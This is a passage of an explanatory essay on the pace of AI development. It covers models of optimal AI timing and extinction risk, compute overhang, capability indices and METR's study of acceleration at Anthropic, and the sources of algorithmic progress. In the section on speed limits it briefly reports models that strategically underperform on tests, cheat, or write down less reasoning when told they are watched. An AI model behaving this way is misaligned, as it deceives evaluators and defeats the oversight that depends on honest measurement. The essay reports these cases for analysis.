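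The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. Suppose the extinction risk is 1% a year. If γ = 1, extra consumption loses value slowly, and society should run AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the extinction risk is instead 2% a year, society should stop immediately in either case.

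In a second model, society takes the whole extinction risk at once when it adopts AI. Jones works out the highest risk worth accepting:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

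Even unlimited wealth justifies little risk if γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people, is 2 or 3. Longer life can justify more risk because a lower chance of dying from other causes directly offsets the danger from AI. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends more on medical advances than on higher incomes.

Jones's models are more useful for deciding when to stop than how fast to go. In them, reaching a given level of technology slowly is as risky as reaching it quickly (the Russian roulette property). They also leave out safety research. Jones notes that when safety research can lower the risk, it may be best to wait until it has done so. Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* by adding the option to pause. Under some assumptions, the best pause is longer than zero, according to an August 2025 correction.

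### People who die during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a cautious policy has to count these deaths. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will eventually kill them.

His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If success added only 20 years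 of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Another year is worth waiting if the fall in the risk of catastrophe outweighs the roughly 2.5% chance that a person dies in that year and misses the benefits. For a few of the cases that Bostrom works out, the best waiting times are:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
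|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly fall in risk is relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. If research doesn't reduce the risk, waiting only leads to more deaths, and if research reduces it very fast, a short wait is enough. Giving less weight to the distant future can change these answers greatly. For example, a discount rate of 3% a year raises the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year from zero to 29 years.

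The most important assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people alive today count. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective and leaves future generations to later work. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not endorse this stance all things considered. A participant in another exchange about the paper defended the choice, arguing that voters and governments take an even narrower view because they give little weight to foreigners, let alone to people who may live thousands of years from now.

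How long to wait depends heavily on whether a delay is weighed against each person's chance of dying or against humanity's. Binder's model maximises the chance that civilisation survives, so the only downside of waiting is the background risk of some other catastrophe. Suppose that this risk is 0.1% a year, the figure from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, and that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table under the same assumptions about AI.

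The mathematician Olle Häggström attacked Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead* he writes that he is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he reaches 65. If the danger is high and research is making progress, the table supports his worry about rushing. Bostrom himself says that the analysis implies no particular policy. His own summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to move quickly until advanced AI exists, then perhaps pause briefly before using it fully.

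### What else would a delay cost?

Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year is an upper limit on the lives that could be lost to a year's delay, because it would apply only if AI ended all death as soon as it arrived. If advanced AI eventually prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would still mean about six million more deaths. Amodei wants to slow down, but he feels this loss personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to make it possible to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

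Two things would reduce the loss. New drugs need clinical trials whatever the pace of AI research, so a delay in AI might not delay treatment by the same amount. Hospitals and laboratories could also keep using existing models during a slowdown. Some loss would remain, though, because a drug discovered a year later will usually reach patients later too.

Delay would also have a large economic cost if the optimists are right. On Jones's assumptions, starting 10% growth a year late, with 2% growth in the meantime, lowers consumption by about 8% for as long as the fast growth lasts. If AI raises growth by only half a percentage point, the loss is about 0.5%. So people who expect the most from AI should also expect delay to cost the most, although many of them expect the greatest dangers as well.

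### Overhang

A slowdown can also make later progress more dangerous. Suppose the compute available for training doubles every year, but a pause leaves it unused for three years. When the pause ends, developers can train with eight times as much compute as before, a situation called an overhang. If researchers have also doubled the efficiency of their methods every year during the pause, effective compute jumps 64-fold. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, and that society would have no chance to get used to the weaker systems in between.

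Suppose, as in the hazard framework's example, that the hazard rises with the square of speed. If companies stop completely for five years and then cross the whole stage in five years at double speed, the hazard during the crossing is 8% a year and the total risk is 33%. Ten years of steady progress would end in the same year with a total risk of 18.1%.

Supporters of slowing down reply that the jump brings compute to the level it would have reached anyway, so the added danger comes from its suddenness, and regulators could lift the limit in steps. If they let training compute double every six months, the eightfold increase would take a year and a half. Supporters also argue that companies would probably buy fewer chips if they expected not to be able to train with them, but companies also need chips to serve customers and could switch them to training on the day a pause ended.

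Pacing should leave a smaller overhang than a pause, since developers keep using some of the new compute and ideas as they arrive. AI Futures Project concedes that even if a training freeze required companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, their staff would still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data before it began.

### What is the extra time for?

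When a delay brings no safety progress, launching now is the best choice at every level of risk in Bostrom's table (top row). Extra time is valuable only if people use it, for instance for safety research. Some of this happens without a plan, as ordinary users notice problems and institutions adapt. Deliberate testing, though, has to be able to change decisions. In another of Bostrom's models, developers test a finished system repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. The tests are worth much less if a company has already settled on its launch date.

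Amodei would use the time for alignment research and for public debate about how society should use AI. He considers the models of 2023 too weak for that research. Bostrom's model gives Amodei's timing some support. Bostrom assumes a "safety windfall" once advanced AI exists, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help with their work. The gains are largest in the first weeks and months and then shrink, so the best pause in his model comes late and is often short. He adds that pausing too early could look pointless and make people less willing to accept a pause later.

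The contrary view is that 2023 was a better time to slow down. That year's open letter proposed using a six-month pause for developers and outside experts to write shared safety rules and for governments to build up their ability to oversee AI. That work does not need advanced models, and it is slow. The European Union, for example, took about two years after adopting its AI Act to start enforcing the duties on general-purpose models. Slowing down early also means that the models rivals could steal, or copy by training on their outputs, are less capable. AI Futures Project acknowledges this advantage, though it considers time gained later more valuable.

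These positions partly concern different kinds of work. A six-month pause in 2023 might have delayed today's models by six months, giving legislators that much longer to prepare, but it would not have given researchers more time with those models before the next ones arrived. Amodei's timing is therefore better for alignment research on capable systems. An earlier start was better for laws and oversight, though governments could have started that work in 2023 without a pause.

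## Can the pace of AI progress be measured?

Researchers can measure AI progress well enough to notice a large change of pace, but not precisely enough for anyone to enforce a numerical speed limit. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The simplest approach is to track models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. But models soon solve nearly all the tasks, which researchers call saturation. Researchers then switch to a harder benchmark, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this leaves no consistent scale for a long-term trend line. Time horizons and capability indices are meant to solve this by putting many tests on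 one scale.

### Time horizons

METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where the length is how long a skilled person needs. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original set ran from snippets of software work that take a person a few seconds to research problems that occupy an expert for eight hours.
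2. Time people with the relevant expertise on the tasks.
3. Run the model on the same tasks and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's chance of success.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half.

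Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points give a k of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would complete about 30% of tasks that take a person 20 hours. A horizon of nearly five hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for an afternoon. The horizon is also measured by how long a person needs for the task, and the model often takes much less time.

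METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026 it added longer tasks to its test set and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year on the new set, or doubled every 3.6 months.

The tasks have since started to become too short to measure the strongest models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives a horizon of about 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimates roughly 40 hours for Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic announced in April. The longest task in the set took 30 hours, so the second figure is an extrapolation. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive, because METR has to wait a month to time a person on a month-long task. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and other METR researchers warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities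 are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, which Todd describes as combining 37 benchmarks. It models the score of model m on benchmark b as:

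score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With an invented slope of 0.1, two benchmarks would produce these scores:

| Model's capability | Easier benchmark (difficulty 130) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 150) |
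|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |
| 170 | 98% | 88% |
| 180 | 99% | 95% |

Epoch AI starts with only the scores and uses a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. For example, the scores of a 2024 model on both an old benchmark and a newer one show how much harder the newer one is.

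The numbers on the scale are a convention. Epoch AI assigns 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale assigns 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water, so it isn't meaningful to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Researchers can still compare rates of progress, because if a trend's slope doubles on one version of the scale, it also doubles on another with a different zero point and unit.

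*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on the ECI, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later models' results. Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. The best fit used a separate line for reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and write out intermediate steps before they answer. That line started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

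WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for those conditions. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a change. Epoch AI warns that the measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Companies can train models intensively on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

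### What counts as acceleration?

Suppose a company's best model doubles its time horizon every six months. Its progress speeds up, stays steady or slows down depending on the scale used to measure it. The bottom row of the table below gives the model's chance of completing a 30-minute task, calculated with the k of 0.58 from Opus 4.5.

| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
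| Horizon in hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Doublings so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Success on a 30-minute task | 60% | 69% | 77% | 83% | 88% |

The gains grow from one to eight when measured in hours, stay the same when measured in doublings, as on a logarithmic scale, and shrink from nine percentage points to five on the 30-minute task. Epoch AI and METR usually plot horizons on a logarithmic scale because the trend is then close to a straight line, which is easier to extend. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't make each doubling an equal improvement in ability. For example, going from a horizon of one second to two is hardly comparable to going from one month to two.

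Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but one point on a benchmark can correspond to a tiny improvement in real ability or a huge one. Scores may still rank models correctly, but they can't by themselves establish that AI improved twice as much this year as last year.

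Lewis's objection is weaker when the pace changes suddenly. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year until October and by 19 points a year afterwards. Smoothly stretching or compressing the scale changes the slopes just before and just after October by the same factor, so progress still becomes 1.9 times as fast at that moment. But companies build only a few frontier models a year, so researchers have to average over many months on each side of the break. Over that time, the models improve enough that the new scale may stretch the earlier and later gains differently.

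### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure the pace inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and internal forecasts, and held about 15 interviews. They did not try the unreleased models, and Anthropic declined a few of their data requests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and notes that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

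METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is that AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement based partly on evidence it could not publish.

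The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 with the release of its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. But when METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The method may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

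METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If Anthropic's progress rose from one unit a year to two, the 80% figure would mean that AI accounted for about 0.8 of the extra unit. Without AI, the company would still have made 1.2 units of progress, so on this reading AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, not twice as fast. The difference matters because Anthropic has set a risk threshold at a doubling caused by AI. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it said it had plausibly already passed that point. METR's *Review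 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted people, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. METR saw no major obstacle, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more.

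METR also listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster than it was. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation. On the other side, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

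Readers can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Publishing them could indeed speed up the whole field, which is a problem for anyone who wants to govern its pace openly. A regulator with legal access could see the evidence without publishing it, but the public would still have to trust the regulator.

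Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities work. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without such a conflict reviewed that person's work.

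### Comparing companies

A company's index may rise at a steady rate even if AI does much of its research. Improvements usually become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, so the company may need ever more effort to keep the same pace, and AI could supply that effort. METR started from similar reasoning about diminishing returns, which had led it to consider a marked acceleration at Anthropic surprising.

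Comparing one company's pace with another's is also hard because their indices may use different benchmarks. In the spring, Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but it was roughly on trend when outsiders converted its score to the ECI. Todd's best guess at the reason was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. A reader of Todd's article replied that both comparisons used the same scores, and that the conversion only compared Mythos with models from other companies.

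### Why staff report far larger gains

In October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. They answered in informal emoji polls on Slack, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The model probably did not make research 12 times as fast, since Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

Part of the gap lies in what "12 times as productive" means. An employee answering a quick poll may be thinking only of the tasks where AI helps most. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a more demanding test to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The test is whether Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The article describes a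 gain that large as very unlikely.

People can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced programmers to use AI on tasks from their own open-source projects. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR (2026) reports that their tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

A second trial, which began in August 2025, suggested a speedup instead. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to 9% more time, so neither result ruled out a slowdown. The trial also probably missed the largest gains. Some programmers refused to join because they might have to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take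 two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR therefore regards the result as a likely lower bound on the speedup. Such trials will become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

Surveys avoid this difficulty but rely on people's impressions. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. METR's employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. In a separate review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

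A productivity gain also shrinks on its way to becoming faster progress, because researchers need compute as well as labour. METR researcher Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa then used an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

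research speed = (researcher productivity)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, a 2.8-fold gain in productivity makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and even a true 12-fold gain would make it only 3.9 times as fast. METR's study implies an AI speed-up of 1.7, which would require researchers to be about 2.5 times as productive. That is close to Kwa's central estimate for the spring, although both calculations rest on rough assumptions. For example, AI may write longer code to do the same job or produce code that nobody needs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain.

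### Turning an index into a speed limit

Measurement error alone would cause disputes over a law that allowed each company's best model to gain at most 10 points a year on a capability index. If a rule barred companies from advancing more than 1.5 times as fast as before October 2025, Anthropic would have broken it according to METR's main estimate of 1.9, but not according to the estimate of 1.4 that includes other developers' models. A court would have to choose between defensible statistical methods, and its choice could affect the company's next model.

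Saturated benchmarks make such errors larger. On the easier benchmark in the earlier example, an error of one percentage point shifts the estimated capability by about 0.4 points when a model scores 50%, but by about 5 points, half of the year's allowance, when it scores 98%. Regulators could add harder tests, but each new test changes the fit and can alter the scores of older models. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its own August assessment partly because its task-based tests had begun to saturate.

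An index based on public releases would also miss the models that matter most for pace, because a company could keep a strong model for its own researchers and release a weaker one. The law would therefore have to cover internal models and define when a model starts to count. METR used the date when most Anthropic employees gained access. Under a speed limit, a company could delay that date by giving a model only to the small team that designs its successor.

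A company could also slow progress on the tested skills while improving others. Programming and mathematics dominate the indices because computers can check the answers. A limit on scores in these indices would do less to restrict abilities such as persuading people or choosing which experiment to run, although good judgement about experiments could speed up AI research more than another gain in coding. Testers can add open-ended tasks, but then people have to grade the answers and may disagree.

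These are instances of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Companies now want their models to score well because high scores attract customers, but a speed limit would give the company closest to the limit a reason to make its models score badly. It could give a model less time and compute during tests than its own researchers use, or train it to fail on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. It could also divide the work among many agents, which can achieve more together than a test of one agent would suggest, as in the Hugging Face incident. These tactics would be hard to predict from past data, since almost nobody has had a reason to use them.

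A model might also underperform on its own initiative, for instance because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also caught many cases of cheating. Such checks depend on models writing down what they are doing, which OpenAI's Astra did much less when told someone was reading.

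Measures that don't rely on tests avoid some of this gaming. Todd's favourite is revenue, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for a model that only looks good on tests. The combined revenue of the leading companies Todd tracks, which exclude Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly businesses adopt AI, and a model that a company keeps for its own research earns nothing directly.

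An index is more useful for triggering investigations than for enforcing a speed limit. If a company's score rose unusually fast, evaluators could examine its unreleased models and interview its researchers, as METR did at Anthropic. A false alarm would take up some weeks of the evaluators' time, whereas a false reading under a speed limit could halt a training run. The company would still have some reason to hide its progress, but less than if a high score automatically stopped its work.

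## Where does AI progress come from, and can the flow of research be tracked?

AI progress comes from more compute, better methods and better training data. Compute is the easiest of these to track, because companies have to buy chips and power them. A new method can spread through a published paper or an engineer who changes jobs, and its value often depends on what other researchers combine it with.

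### Adding up the sources of growth

Because effective compute is a product, the growth factors of physical compute and efficiency multiply, and their logarithms add:

ln(growth in effective compute) = ln(growth in physical compute) + ln(growth in efficiency)

If a company's training compute grows fourfold in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. If a government froze the company's training compute, effective compute would still triple.

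*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to convert such figures into capability. A model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold (a factor of e). The company's models would therefore gain about 16 points in the normal year and 7 in the frozen one, so the freeze would remove a little over half of the company's progress.

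The real growth rate of training compute is close to the one in the example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at about fivefold a year for the largest models, which would mean 3,000 times as much compute by 2030. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Estimates of how quickly algorithms become more efficient vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) estimates only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood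 driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

If physical compute grows fivefold a year, these estimates imply:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share of growth left if compute froze |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 8-fold | 23% |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 15-fold | 41% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 50-fold | 59% |

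The last column measures growth in logarithms. The range is wide partly because companies have published little about their training compute since 2024. Ho's 2024 study also assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. He thinks the evidence supports "several times per year" but not a more specific number.

### A few large changes or many small ones?

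Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much individual improvements contributed to past progress. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the newer components made training 7.9 times as efficient, including the gain from the Transformer, the design today's language models use in place of the older LSTM. Ho's 2024 study implied a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

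Gundlach and colleagues think scale explains most of the gap. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as they trained larger models, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and obtained these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
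| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the smaller changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The total is about 3,360-fold, and two large changes account for 88% of it. Ho's 2024 study considered whether new methods help more at larger scales and judged the effect negligible. The newer study benefits from direct experiments, but its largest models had only 29 million parameters, and it extrapolates across at least four orders of magnitude of compute. Its coverage also ends in 2023, before reasoning models, which Ho estimates added roughly another tenfold gain.

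If gains depend on scale, a compute freeze would also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers invented nothing and trained the same kind of Transformer with about four times as much compute every year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would still grow by 63% a year. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would not grow at all. So part of measured algorithmic progress may be the gain from using an old idea at a larger scale. If the threefold annual gain in the earlier example included such a 1.63-fold part, a freeze would reduce it to about 1.8-fold.

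A freeze could also make good ideas harder to recognise. A method that helps only in large models may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small experiment. The reverse also happens. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Better data may matter more to AI progress than any change in model design. Ho notes that tenfold progress a year would imply a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs and were released almost six years apart. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily or generate with other models. Capabilities also improved in the year before Ho wrote, even though training compute hardly grew, and better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does. Gundlach and colleagues credit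 better datasets with at most a threefold gain, but they ran no experiments on data and call that figure highly uncertain.

### Combining ideas

Both large and small changes build on earlier ideas. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to create new ones. The number of possible pairs among n ideas is n(n − 1)/2, so ten ideas make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Weitzman concluded that people's capacity to turn promising combinations into something usable eventually limits growth, because the number of combinations grows much faster.

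The economist Brian Arthur argues similarly in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that every technology is made of earlier ones and can become a component of later ones. In a computer simulation, he and Wolfgang Polak started with a simple logic gate, joined parts at random and kept the useful circuits as new parts. Complicated circuits appeared only after simpler ones had provided the building blocks. Such building blocks can look trivial when they first appear, which makes research hard to police.

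Suppose a laboratory can test 500 combinations a year. It needs about a month to test every pair of ten ideas, and about ten years to test every pair of a hundred. AI researchers that work ten times as fast would cut the ten years to one. But a hundred ideas make 161,700 groups of three, and the faster laboratory would need about 32 years to test them all.

Researchers have to test ideas together because the gains from each one alone don't reliably predict the combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested, they got 21.7-fold, but the changes together delivered only 7.9-fold.

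AI can already test every pairing of existing methods when there are few of them and a computer can score the results. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, a 2025 paper, describes a system that took 11 existing methods for merging data on individual cells and tried to combine each of the 55 pairs. It did the same for the 28 pairs of eight methods for forecasting COVID-19. For each pair, a language model explained how the two methods differed, and a search program then wrote and scored new versions that combined their best parts.

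*AIM* (2026), which presents a system for managing research ideas, assumes that automated researchers generally can't evaluate every plausible idea because building and checking each one is expensive. Experiments already use most of companies' research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments.

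AI could relieve this limit by choosing better experiments rather than running more of them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence that AI can predict which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. If AI could reliably discard nine out of ten bad combinations in advance, the effect would be much like having ten times as many laboratories.

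METR (2026) tried to measure how far AI can replace people in this kind of search. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which people improve an algorithm more cheaply than AI does. In the NanoGPT speedrun, each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on AI agents, METR estimated their horizon at between zero and $3,000. In those preliminary runs, from July 2026, AI was therefore cheaper than people for at most about the first 1% of improvement.

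### Does AI's contribution feed on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues describe the feedback from better AI to faster research as a product of three numbers. The first is the return to research, meaning how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. They set it at 1, because both have grown about threefold a year. The second is how much each extra index point raises research productivity, which they put at roughly 9% since coding agents arrived. The third is the 6.5 points that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds:

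1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

Without additional staff or compute, progress accelerates only if the product is above 1. At 0.59, one improvement leads to another about 59% as large, then to one about 34% as large, and later improvements keep shrinking. For the product to exceed 1, each index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

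The result depends heavily on the uncertain rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort still grows threefold, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the product to 1.2, above the threshold. But if much of the efficiency gain comes from using more compute, the calculation overstates researchers' contribution and the product falls again. Ho thinks compute shortages will probably prevent a runaway acceleration, though he doesn't rule one out.

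Even a product above 1 might speed up progress only temporarily, because AI may improve some parts of training much more than others. If two necessary steps each use half the compute and AI removes almost all of the compute needed for one, total efficiency only about doubles. Further gains would then have to come from the other step.

### How ideas spread

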